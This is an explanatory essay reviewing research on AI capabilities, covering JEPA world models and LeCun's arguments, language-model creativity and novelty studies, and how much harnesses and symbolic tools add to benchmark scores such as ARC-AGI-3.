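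Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, argues that the condition of a unique solution fails in the case that motivates the theorem, where both members of a pair show the same scene. Suppose there are three scenes, and each encoding is a single number:

| | Dog | Cat | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| First encoder | 1.22 | −1.22 | 0 |
| Second encoder | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1.41 |

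Each encoder gives every picture of the dog the same number, so neither makes any prediction error. Both sets of encodings also have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so training doesn't favor either encoder. But the first puts the dog and the cat at opposite ends, while the second puts them together. Because each encoding is a single number, the only possible "rotation" is to reverse all the signs, which doesn't turn one encoder into the other.

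The proof still holds if some pairs connect different but related scenes in a way that singles out one solution. But it also assumes that each observation reveals the scene's whole state, which a caption never does. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that none of their experiments meets the theorem's conditions exactly. In *Good Views Are Not Enough*, Xu (2026) constructs further cases, with penalties similar to SIGReg, in which even the best possible encoder keeps details of a single observation that aren't part of the scene.

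These criticisms don't affect the measured scores, but they mean the theorem is only weak support for expecting real networks to converge. The theorem also doesn't cover JEPAs that predict the effects of actions, the kind a robot needs.

The similarity between encoders is useful in a hybrid system. Balestriero and LeCun connected fixed image encoders to a language model through a single rotation-like map, fitted on 30,000 captioned images. The language model had trained only on text, yet the system could caption new images. It scored 0.838 on a measure of similarity to human captions, compared with 0.918 for a system whose encoder had trained on 400 million captioned images.

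### What language models have learned about the world

The same paper contains some of the best evidence that text-trained models learn more about the physical world than LeCun's argument suggests. The researchers used a method by Schnaus and colleagues that takes a set of images and a set of captions, without information about which caption belongs to which image, and rotates the encodings of one set until their overall shape fits the other's. The two sets would have no common shape if the language model had learned nothing about which visible things resemble each other.

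With Qwen3-8B as the text model, the method chose the right label for 83.4% of images from ten categories, such as ships and frogs, where guessing would get 10% right. With CLIP's text encoder, it got 84.0%. Text evidently contains a good deal of information about how visible things relate. Model size or breadth of training also seems to matter, since a language model with 109 million parameters got only 25.5%. The test covers categories, not motion or force, so it doesn't show whether Qwen could predict what happens when someone pulls a plate from the bottom of a pile.

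Language models have also exceeded some of LeCun's predictions. In the 2024 interview, he said that they could reason, plan and remember only in a very primitive way, if at all. GPT-5 has since solved about as many standard planning problems as an established planner, and language models have found proofs of famous conjectures. In his 2025 slides, LeCun argues that long answers are bound to fail because every token carries a small, independent risk of leading the answer astray. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all five documents with 1,000 room swaps right, typically writing about 27,700 tokens for each. For even a 90% chance of success at that length, the risk per token would have to be below 4 in a million. Either the model's errors are that rare or it corrects them, so LeCun's argument is a poor guide to what long answers can achieve.

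This evidence is less useful for answering LeCun's questions about dinner tables and driving, because none of it comes from a machine moving real objects. Training on video doesn't guarantee understanding either. The network that predicted orbits almost perfectly was trained on simulated motion rather than text, and it still didn't learn Newton's law.

World models are also still fragile. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May supported the theory behind JEPA but showed that current models "stay brittle". In Balestriero and LeCun's later tests on photo captions, for example, 3 of 36 training runs with the standard SIGReg weight suddenly collapsed, and so did the runs with every other weight they tried. Limiting the size of each training step prevented most of these collapses.

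### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, where he is executive chairman. The company has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times. In his slides, LeCun describes its goal as building systems that can understand any environment, remember, plan at several levels and do new tasks without training. He lists industries from aerospace to healthcare as possible customers.

AMI has disclosed little about how it will reach its goals. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, quotes Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice president of world models, as saying that AMI is in a "research and building phase". He would not discuss product plans. AMI has explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors with partners, but Begeek's *World models* (2026) reports that even partners and suppliers of world-model companies sometimes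 don't know what those companies are working on. Outsiders therefore have to judge the approach mainly by academic papers, most of which test small models on narrow tasks. The secrecy isn't evidence that the approach is failing, because it could be protecting a good idea from competitors.

LeCun said at Brown that, at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path to human-level intelligence, but they would not have reached it by then.

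## Can these systems create something new?

A language model can easily write a sentence that nobody has written before, so new wording is weak evidence of creativity. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a pun or an analogy does. Exploratory creativity finds new things within accepted rules, such as a new chess opening. Transformational creativity changes the rules, as mathematicians did when they gave up Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found other consistent geometries.

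### What narrows the range

A language model's pretraining loss is lowest when its probabilities match those of its training text. If 30% of people's metaphors for time are about rivers, 30% of an ideal base model's will be too, and it will produce rare metaphors as often as people do. So critics are only partly right when they say, as they often do, that language models must be unoriginal because training favours the likely continuation.

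The way a program chooses tokens can exclude rare ones. A common method, top-p sampling, keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them one by one until their combined probability reaches a limit such as 90%. Suppose after "Time is a", a model gives "river" 60%, "thief" 25%, "weaver" 8%, and hundreds of other words a combined 7%. The first three add up to 93%, so the program ignores all the others.

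Later training can narrow the range much further. Rewarding each answer separately does not reward variety. If judges slightly prefer rivers to weavers, a model gets the most reward by always choosing the river, unless its developers also penalise it for moving far from the base model. Rewarding correct answers can have the same effect. The model that Cheng and colleagues trained on mathematics used fewer solution methods per question than its base model.

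### Planning the punchline

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that next-token training itself makes some kinds of creativity hard to learn. One of its examples is the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The natural way to invent it is to start from "sneakers" and look for two things the word connects, but "sneakers" comes last in the text.

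One small task tests whether a model can create something new. It uses a hidden network of parents, each with its own children. The model sees examples that list two children and then their shared parent, and it has to produce new ones. By the time it predicts the parent in training, it can already see both children, so it only has to look up the parent they share. It therefore never learns to choose a parent first, and has to learn which children go together pair by pair. With 10 parents and 50 children each, that means learning up to 24,500 pairs, whereas a model that chose the parent first would need to learn only 500 links between parents and children.

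Another task asks for three points that all connect to each other. Like the first, it tests combinational creativity, because the model has to combine stored facts. Two more tasks test exploratory creativity by asking for new lists of links that form a circle or a line when rearranged. The score is the share of outputs that are valid, absent from the training data and different from one another. For example, if a model writes 100 outputs and 20 are invalid, 50 are copies of training examples and 10 are duplicates, it scores 0.20.

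As a remedy, Nagarajan and colleagues trained the model to predict all the tokens of an example at once, without seeing the earlier ones, so that it couldn't use the children to look up the parent. In a model with 2 billion parameters, this raised the score nearly fivefold on the two combinational tasks, and the model copied far fewer training examples. They also tried diffusion models, which fill in a whole text over several rounds. These scored up to five times as high as a transformer of similar size trained on next tokens.

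The other remedy, seed-conditioning, puts a string of random characters in front of every training example and a new random string in front of every request. The model then gives varied answers even when it always picks the most likely token. The researchers don't know why meaningless strings work so well. One of their guesses is that a string helps the model settle on one idea at the start, instead of working with many ideas at once.

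These tasks are tiny, and the "new" outputs follow a pattern the model has already seen. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the advantage of multi-token training to shrink with more data. When they tried it on news summaries, variety rose only slightly, and only in the larger models. A modern chatbot can also write a chain of thought and pick "sneakers" there before it writes the joke. The experiments don't cover this, though the researchers doubt that writing out every candidate is an efficient way to search a very large space.

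### Do all models give the same answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much ordinary chatbots' answers vary. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real users' questions. A program then scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 meaning the same. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Alibaba models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

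These similarity scores are hard to interpret. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they look alike even when their ideas differ. In their tests, 20% to 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas scored above 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues collected passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. But neither team collected answers from people, so their results can't show whether the models' answers are more uniform than those of a crowd of human writers.

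Jiang and colleagues' main example was a request for a metaphor about time, which they said produced two groups of answers, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues put this request to 15 newer models, 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver. Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried.

Most responses gave a single metaphor, and 85.1% of those used the river. Another 132 responses offered several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 images that the models used appeared only in these lists. The models evidently have many other images available but seldom use them when they give a single answer. Changing the prompt reliably increased variety, so users can partly reduce this narrowness. The test is also somewhat unfair to the models, because they start a new conversation each time and can't remember their earlier answers. A person asked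 for the same metaphor 50 times would remember those answers and avoid repeating them.

### Stories and research ideas

The results of direct comparisons with people depend heavily on who the judges are. In *Art or Artifice?* (2024), Chakrabarty and colleagues asked ten creative writing experts to apply 14 yes-or-no tests to 48 stories. Stories by professional authors passed three to ten times as many tests as those by language models.

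Tests of research ideas at first gave the opposite result. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited over 100 researchers in language technology to write ideas and to review both these and a model's ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the researchers', though slightly less feasible.

A reviewer can easily mistake an unfamiliar idea for a new one. For *All That Glitters Is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research proposals, and the experts judged that 24% paraphrased or borrowed heavily from existing work. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers carry out ideas from a model and from people. The model's ideas had been rated higher beforehand, but their ratings fell much more than those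 of the human ideas once reviewers could see the finished projects, and the difference disappeared.

These studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current ones. Nagarajan and colleagues expect such comparisons to remain disputed, because the ratings are subjective and it is hard to establish whether the output of a model trained on most of the web is original.

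### Does science need a community?

In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, Harry Collins says he thinks that better models of this kind won't help. He draws a distinction close to Boden's between exploratory and transformational creativity. In a closed space, such as chess, Go or protein folding, people have already agreed on the data and the rules, and a computer can make discoveries, including some that no person could make. But much of science consists of deciding what to look for and what counts as a result. In the 1980s, a program called BACON supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws, but its data already fitted them, whereas Kepler had to separate the pattern from the noise.

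Collins holds that people make such decisions as members of groups. No single speaker controls how English changes, and scientists absorb the knowledge of their field by taking part in its language and activities. When an unforeseen problem appears, the community invents words for it. A language model learns from the text these groups produce, so on this view it can imitate a member very well without being able to help settle a new question.

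This is a good objection to the idea that a model could do all of science alone from a fixed collection of text, but it is less convincing as evidence of a permanent limit. If a new term counts only once a community adopts it, a human genius working in isolation also fails the test, and a model would pass if scientists adopted its term.

Mathematicians already treat models somewhat like colleagues. Quanta Magazine reports that Ben Green of the University of Oxford found an elegant new version of an AI proof through conversations with OpenAI's Astra, and that he says "no human originality is claimed". Another mathematician, Bryce Kerr, asks AI to explain the main ideas of such proofs, as one might ask a human author. But mathematics is about as closed as a space can be, so better evidence against Collins would be a category that a model proposed and that experimental scientists then began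 to use.

### Einstein's lift

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who worked on AlphaProof, thinks the missing element is physical experience. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he separates three kinds of inference: deduction works out what follows from a rule, induction finds a rule that fits many cases, and abduction guesses an explanation for something surprising. He says language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but can't make the abductive leap to new premises.

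The case study is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory was extremely accurate. Its one known failure was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost nothing to correct.

Einstein instead imagined a physicist in a closed lift that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of several objects, the floor reaches them all at once, so they seem to fall together, as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally the same. Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive the rest of the theory from Einstein's premises. To find the premises, it would need a world model it can act in, a more physically consistent successor to Genie, so that it could cut the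 lift's cable and see what happens.

Several papers dispute the role of the body. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) cites Max Planck as a counterexample, since his idea that energy comes in fixed amounts arose from a contradiction in the theory, without any sensory experience. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) describes other replies, including that the leap isn't a single ability and that its hardest part may be giving up an old premise.

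The proposed remedy also has a problem. Newton's laws already predict what the physicist in the lift would see, so a language model can work it out without a simulator. Einstein's leap was to treat two situations as equivalent, and watching a simulation doesn't supply that step. Zahavy divides the thought experiment into imagining an observation and explaining it, and accepts that ARC puzzles test the second ability. GPT-6.2 Astra now solves nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. This result counts against the claim that these models can't make abductive guesses at all, although finding the rule behind a few coloured grids is far easier than rethinking gravity, partly because the solver knows a simple rule exists.

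*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) calls Zahavy's limit debated for another reason: laboratory work has confirmed some predictions from hypotheses generated by an AI system called Co-Scientist. But a hypothesis can be correct without new premises, so these results answer a weaker claim than Zahavy's. Asking today's models to discover relativity wouldn't test his claim, because their training text explains relativity. A fair test would need a model trained only on text from 1907 or earlier.

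### Building better objects

Zahavy limits the proposal to the physical sciences, but mathematics makes it easiest to compare a model's discoveries with the best human work. *The Endless Exam* (Zhang, 2026) tests nine models on 69 problems, each of which requires the model to construct the best object it can. One problem is to build the largest network in which every point has at most four links and any two points are at most five steps apart. A program checks the object and compares it with a reference. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra built a network of 203 points. The best published one has 364, so Astra scored 203/364, or 0.56.

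For 30 of the problems, the reference is the best published result. For the other 39, Zhang's own programs produced it. These are the average scores at high reasoning effort:

| | Published records | Zhang's baselines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.76 | 1.04 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| GPT-6 Astra with code and web access | 0.998 | 1.76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with code and web access | 0.985 | 2.43 |

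Astra's 1.04 means it slightly beat the baselines on average, but some of them may be weaker than published constructions. No model beat any of the 30 published records. With tools, Astra matched 29 of them, which is weak evidence of invention because it could look for the published constructions on the web. The failure to beat a record is also weak evidence of a limit, because each model had one attempt at each problem and at most two hours, even with tools. AlphaEvolve has improved on published results of this kind with a much longer search.

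One of Astra's answers is a clear case of combination. Asked for a large cap set in 12 dimensions, it took two six-dimensional cap sets of 112 points each and paired every point of one with every point of the other, which gives 112 × 112 = 12,544 points, or 97% of the reference. Building large cap sets as products of smaller ones is a known method, so the answer was competent but not new.

Models have beaten human records in a programming game. In TIS-100, players write programs for a grid of tiny imaginary processors and compete to make them fast and short. For Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026), 16 models received the manual but not the leaderboard, where players had been posting results for a decade. On 18 of 55 puzzles, the models found 133 new best trade-offs between speed and size, including three outright speed records. Within days, human players had used the models' programs as starting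 points and improved on most of them. Both the models and the players were exploring under fixed rules.

### The elliptic-curve records

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + 4x + 4. Number theorists study its rational points, whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions. On this curve, they include (0, 2) and (1, 3). The line y = x + 2 touches the curve at (0, 2) and crosses it at (1, 3), so anyone who knows the first point can construct the second. The rank of a curve is the number of independent points, which can't be constructed from each other in this way. Nobody knows whether ranks have a limit.

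In *Anthropic's AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*, Bischoff reports that mathematicians took 18 years to get from a curve of rank 28 to one of rank at least 29, found in 2024. In August 2026, Levent Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell used an unreleased version of Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and at least 31 within a few days. The rank-31 result is easy to check because *curve #302* on the Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard lists 31 independent points. *Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions* (Costa and Lozano-Robledo, 2026) dates another rank-30 curve, by Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun, to 2025, so Claude's first new rank may have been 31. In October, Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li reached rank 32.

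According to Quanta Magazine, the AI-assisted searches behind these records used a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. It starts from an elliptic surface, a formula that gives a different curve for each value of a number t. *Three lectures on elliptic surfaces and curves of high rank* (Elkies, 2007) describes a surface of rank 17, so nearly every value of t gives a curve with at least 17 independent points. The next step is to search for values of t that give many more.

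The new curves are what Boden calls exploration. Elkies had already worked out where to look. Alpöge and Howell both know the field well, and they chose a problem that already had a good method and answers that were easy to check. But their prompt was relatively simple, so they probably didn't guide Claude through the search step by step.

### Has any model changed the space?

A stronger candidate for transformational creativity is a multiplication algorithm that OpenAI released among its results in October. The best earlier method for multiplying two n-digit numbers took a number of steps proportional to n log n, and most experts believed that nothing could beat it. The new algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to n(log n)^(1−ε), where ε is a small positive number. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026), David Harvey, who helped discover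 the earlier method, finds the new bound plausible and praises the model's "brilliant ideas". He remarks that most of the other results, by contrast, "were at least supposed to be true".

The algorithm doesn't change the rules of computation, so in the strict sense it is exploratory too, but it shows that experts were wrong about what the rules allow. Whether that counts as transformation depends on how one defines the space. General relativity breaks the rules of Newtonian physics, but it also belongs to the space of all possible theories of gravity. The claim that language models only explore therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the space. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is similarly hard to classify, because it combined older ideas but also gave number theorists a substitute for repeated zeros that works with ordinary primes.

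These results don't refute Collins's or Zahavy's argument, because neither depends on models being bad at hard problems. In every case here, people had posed the problem and agreed on what would count as a solution. The results do show that a system that doesn't choose its own questions can still find things that experts had missed or thought impossible.

### Widening and filtering

A checker picks out a model's good proposals, so it helps only if the model produces some. It doesn't by itself make the proposals more varied. Search loops go further because each attempt can build on earlier successes. Reinforcement learning often narrows the range of proposals, although on suitable problems it can also teach procedures that the base model practically never used. Multi-token training and random seeds widen the range directly, but the evidence for them comes mostly from small tasks. Asking the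 model for several different answers takes far fewer resources. Variety has no value on its own, as random text shows, so all these methods still need some way to recognise a good result.

Experiments add results that can contradict everything the model has read. Abduction starts from this kind of surprise, and rearranging existing text can't guarantee one. Neither can a simulator, since it shows only what its training data or its programmers put there. The laboratory tests of Co-Scientist's hypotheses are a step toward using experiments this way, though the reported successes confirmed what the system had already predicted.

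## How much do the added parts contribute?

A hybrid system may beat a language model because of its added part, because its developers tailored it to the test, or because it used more computing power. To separate these explanations, researchers have to test the model alone, the added part alone, and the two together, each with the same amount of computing power. An ablation is an experiment that starts with the full system and removes one part at a time.

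Suppose a model alone solves 40% of a set of problems, an added part alone solves 10%, and the combination solves 70%. The part adds 30 percentage points to the model, and the model adds 60 to the part. These gains total 90 points, more than the combination's whole score, because some problems require both and are counted in both gains. No single figure gives the part's share of the score, but someone who already has the model will mostly care about the 30 points.

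That figure can change when both systems get the same budget. If the combination costs twice as much to run as the model alone, the model should get twice its usual budget, which might raise its score to 55% and halve the part's contribution. The figure can also change as models improve. If next year's model solves 68% alone and 72% with the part, the contribution has fallen to 4 points. Once a model alone scores close to 100%, the test can no longer show whether the part helps.

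Published results seldom show how much each added part contributes. In 2025, xAI's Grok 4 scored 25.4% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in over 100 subjects. Scientific American reports that it scored 38.6% with tools and 44.4% in a version that used several agents. The tools included code execution and web search, and these scores don't show how much of the 13-point gain came from each.

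### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to experiment to learn what each action does and what counts as winning. When the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the test in March, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people who were also new to the game.

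A model can't play a game without some software around it, so no test measures the model alone. ARC Prize's standard setup gives every model the same simple interface, without tools. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes much of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to this setup. After each action, the software discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game afresh every turn. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on one setting that keeps the reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarises a long history instead of cutting it off.

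ARC Prize now reports results for both kinds of setup:

| Model | Games | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Semi-private | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI ran the first of these comparisons itself. The adapted setup would look even better at equal cost, because its 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while the standard setup's 62.7% run cost about $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapted setup with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the standard setup with maximum effort. With effort set to "none", there is presumably little private reasoning to keep, so most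 of that advantage probably comes from how the adapted setup handles the history.

The Next Web's headline is only partly right. Scores on the standard setup rose from under 1% to 70.3% in eight months, and better models probably account for most of that rise. The same two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to only 38.3%, though on a different set of games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize defended its standard setup by saying that leaving out each company's own settings keeps comparisons fair. But OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so the standard setup removes something they were trained to use.

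The adapted setup adds memory but no logic. Astra could run code only in a third setup, called PRO-LONG, where it wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. This is an impressive use of symbolic tools, but they could add almost nothing to the 99.9% score. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, so they are weak evidence about what code adds to messier work.

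Running code may matter more for small models. ARC Prize gave its first mid-year award to a small open model from Tufa Labs that plays by writing and running Python. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs then won the year's ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an ordinary language model from October, at 5.81%. But the contest had its own hidden games, and the entrants prepared for them, so the difference between these scores doesn't measure how much Python contributed.

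### One rule against repetition

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, tested how much the harness, the software around a model, matters when the model is small. They ran five harnesses, including their own, Mingbird, with each of four open models on 18 tasks, such as retrieving records and editing files over several steps. A program scored only the files each run left behind, from 0 to 1.

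| Model size | Mingbird | pi | goose | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 billion | 0.664 | 0.172 | 0.186 | 0.112 | 0.012 |
| 1.9 billion | 0.593 | 0.409 | 0.372 | 0.295 | 0.029 |
| 3.7 billion (another model family) | 0.762 | 0.714 | 0.262 | 0.000 | 0.279 |
| 4.7 billion | 0.968 | 0.893 | 0.718 | 0.632 | 0.150 |

The smallest model with Mingbird did slightly better than the largest model with OpenCode. But its score fell to 0.503 and 0.431 when Wang and Huang repeated the runs, so this comparison is fragile. Mingbird's lead over goose was much more stable in the repeats.

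Wang and Huang designed Mingbird around six automatic checks that run when the model signals that it has finished. Switching off all six lowered the average by 0.080 for the smallest model and 0.117 for the next smallest, and made almost no difference for the other two, but all four changes could be due to chance.

A much simpler rule, which stops the model from making the same tool call over and over, seems to have contributed more. Without it, the smallest model's average score fell by 0.411. On eight tasks, the model produced at least some of the required files with the rule but none without it, and the reverse never happened. The size of the fall is uncertain because a task's score at this model size changes by 0.37 on average from one run to the next, but a split of eight to none is unlikely to be luck.

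The logs show how such a rule can help. When the smallest model ran in pi, it tried to list a folder, got an error because it had mistyped the path, and issued the same command 274 times until its context was full. In Mingbird, the same model also started repeating itself on the same task, but the harness disabled the repeated call and, after ten more attempts, cleared most of the context. The model then wrote the file and scored 0.786.

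Wang and Huang conclude that four model sizes can't settle whether better models need less help from a harness. Mingbird's lead over its best rival shrinks from 0.478 with the smallest model to 0.075 with the largest. But the gap between the best and worst harness grows from 0.65 to 0.82, partly because mini-swe-agent requires a reply format that most of these models fail to follow. The earlier studies they cite also have conflicting results. In one, the most capable of five models gained the most from a better harness. In another, with ten models, more capable models gained less on fixing reported bugs but more on open-ended programming.

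### Comparisons at the same size

*REASON* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurosymbolic systems with ordinary language models on complex reasoning, mathematics and question answering. It reports that the hybrids consistently beat language models of comparable size, and that small hybrids could match or beat much larger commercial models.

Systems of comparable size can differ in running time, because a logic solver has no parameters but can take a long time to run. In the six hybrids that Wan and colleagues timed, the symbolic or probabilistic part took between 35% and 64% of the running time. AlphaGeometry's symbolic part did 19.3% of the arithmetic but took 63.8% of the time, because graphics chips handle the irregular steps of a logical search poorly. Another hybrid, which fills in missing text under strict constraints, needed over five minutes for one task on a desktop machine.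 Wan and colleagues propose a chip to speed up such work, so they have a reason to stress how slow it is now. They also found AlphaGeometry more than twice as efficient on mathematics as language models that reason in text.

Many of these hybrids were also built for particular tasks, so a fairer comparison would be with a language model of the same size and equally specialised training. Such training can make a big difference. After it, the 8-billion-parameter model that learned to write fast graphics-chip code outperformed much larger models, without using a symbolic solver as it wrote. A result from Wan and colleagues is more informative about where the hybrids' ability comes from. When two of the hybrids used a smaller language model, with 7 billion parameters, their accuracy stayed about the same, so much of their ability probably came from the solver.

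### When a symbolic part makes things worse

In Goedecke's example, a coding agent built a tool that used a logic solver to find contradictions between notes. The tool never worked.

Suppose one note reads "Ana moved to Lisbon in May" and a later one reads "Ana walks to her office in Madrid every morning". Most readers would notice the conflict immediately, but a solver can detect it only if someone has translated both notes into matching terms and added a rule that nobody walks from Lisbon to Madrid before work. Each new pair of notes may need another rule. Goedecke points out that no mechanical method can decide in general whether two ordinary sentences express the same claim. When the user asked why the tool didn't work, the agent explained that this was a well-known unsolved problem.

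A language model could compare the notes instead, either in a large batch or pair by pair. Checking every pair takes a lot of computation, though, because 1,000 notes make 499,500 pairs. Goedecke is retelling someone else's experience and gives no measurements, so his example shows that a symbolic part can be the wrong choice, but not how often.

Translation into logic has caused trouble before. Since 1984, people working on a project called Cyc have written down common-sense knowledge by hand, now more than 25 million statements. In 2023, Marcus and Cyc's founder, Doug Lenat, had GPT-3 translate a question into Cyc's language: had someone touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date? Scientific American reports that the translation looked right at first, but in one of its statements the date was touching the object. Today's models would probably do better, but a solver,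 like a planner, can't detect a wrong translation.

A network can also satisfy a rule without learning what the rule was meant to teach. Marra and colleagues give the example of a network that sees three pictures of handwritten digits and learns only from the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can always satisfy the rule by reading every picture as 0. They also warn that wrong or overly strict constraints can lower a system's performance.

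### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) gives one explanation of this record. Sutton argues that since the 1950s, researchers have repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into AI systems. This often helps at first, but general methods that can use more computing power eventually overtake these systems. He singles out two such methods, search and learning. In 2025, he told Nature that the lesson still applied.

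Results on the ARC puzzles fit this account well. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-6.2 Astra did far better than AlexNot, which uses hand-written operations, but cost far more per puzzle. Sutton's argument also implies that better models will stop needing fixes like Mingbird's rule against repetition, though Wang and Huang tested the rule only on their smallest model.

Some critics of the essay cite Stockfish, the best chess program, which combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of possible moves. This is a weak counterexample, because search is one of the general methods Sutton recommends. AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve also use search. A Python interpreter doesn't contradict the lesson either, since it contains no knowledge of mazes or matrices, and the model decides what to program.

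Sutton's argument is therefore mainly about who supplies the knowledge, not whether a system uses symbols. It also leaves open how long a hand-built part stays useful. Someone who needs a robot to work this year can sensibly use a part that will be obsolete in five years. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, takes a similar view and says she will use anything that makes her robots better.

### Marcus's claim of vindication

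Gary Marcus sees the same record as a victory for hybrids. His doubts about neural networks go back to a 1998 experiment, which he describes in Leah Hoffmann's interview *‘Not on the Best Path’*. He trained small networks to copy numbers written in binary, using only even numbers. They could copy some new even numbers but consistently failed on odd ones. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, as in 100 for 4 and 110 for 6, so the training never taught the networks to write a final 1. Marcus concludes that such networks approximate a rule near their training examples without learning the rule, and he proposes combining them with classical symbolic AI.

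In 2025, after two leading models did better when they could run Python, Marcus wrote in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that neurosymbolic AI was "quietly winning". He and Vaishak Belle have since argued that combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning is the most promising path. They call neurosymbolic AI a "broad church" and still see problems with reliable reasoning in large models. On this view, the code interpreters, harnesses and proof checkers in today's products are what Marcus had long recommended.

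A commenter in the forum discussion *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI* objected that if a Python interpreter counts, the big AI companies have been "winning" since 2022. The thesis would then be trivial, because nearly every commercial program contains explicit rules, so nearly any product with a language model in it would qualify.

Marcus replies in a 2026 post that he never considered the companies' use of harnesses and neurosymbolic tools a failure, and points to earlier articles in which he welcomed it. He can also show that prominent researchers once rejected symbols altogether, so the claim that symbols help was not trivial to them. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who in 2015 compared symbols to the luminiferous aether, a substance that physicists once wrongly believed carried light.

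This is a good answer to the charge that Marcus changed his position, but it doesn't fully answer the charge that the thesis is trivial. Few people now deny that a language model should be able to run code. If the thesis is only that, we can't use it to predict which symbolic parts will still be useful with the next model.

### A weak thesis and a strong one

The weak thesis about hybrid systems is that symbolic tools help language models. The strong thesis is that neural networks can't reason reliably without symbolic machinery, either built in or attached.

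The weak thesis predicts that a system will do worse on at least some tasks when it loses its tools, and this is clearly true. GPT-6 Sol, for example, was far better at tracing long programs when it could run code. Even if a future model could trace them all in text, an interpreter would do it faster and with less compute, so running code will probably remain useful. The tool for finding contradictions didn't help, but the weak thesis doesn't predict that every symbolic part will.

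The strong thesis makes the riskier prediction that networks without symbolic machinery will keep failing on sufficiently long or unfamiliar problems, however much training they get. Specific failures are poor tests of this. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* notes that newer models soon got right most of the examples on Marcus's lists of GPT's errors. Marcus accepted that newer models were more likely to get any given example right but held that the underlying problem remained. He may be right, but the claim is testable only if it specifies in advance which kinds of problem networks will keep failing on.

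Results from the past two years count against the strong thesis as a general claim. Language models working in ordinary English reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad without using a proof checker during the contest. GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games without running code, and used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of the levels.

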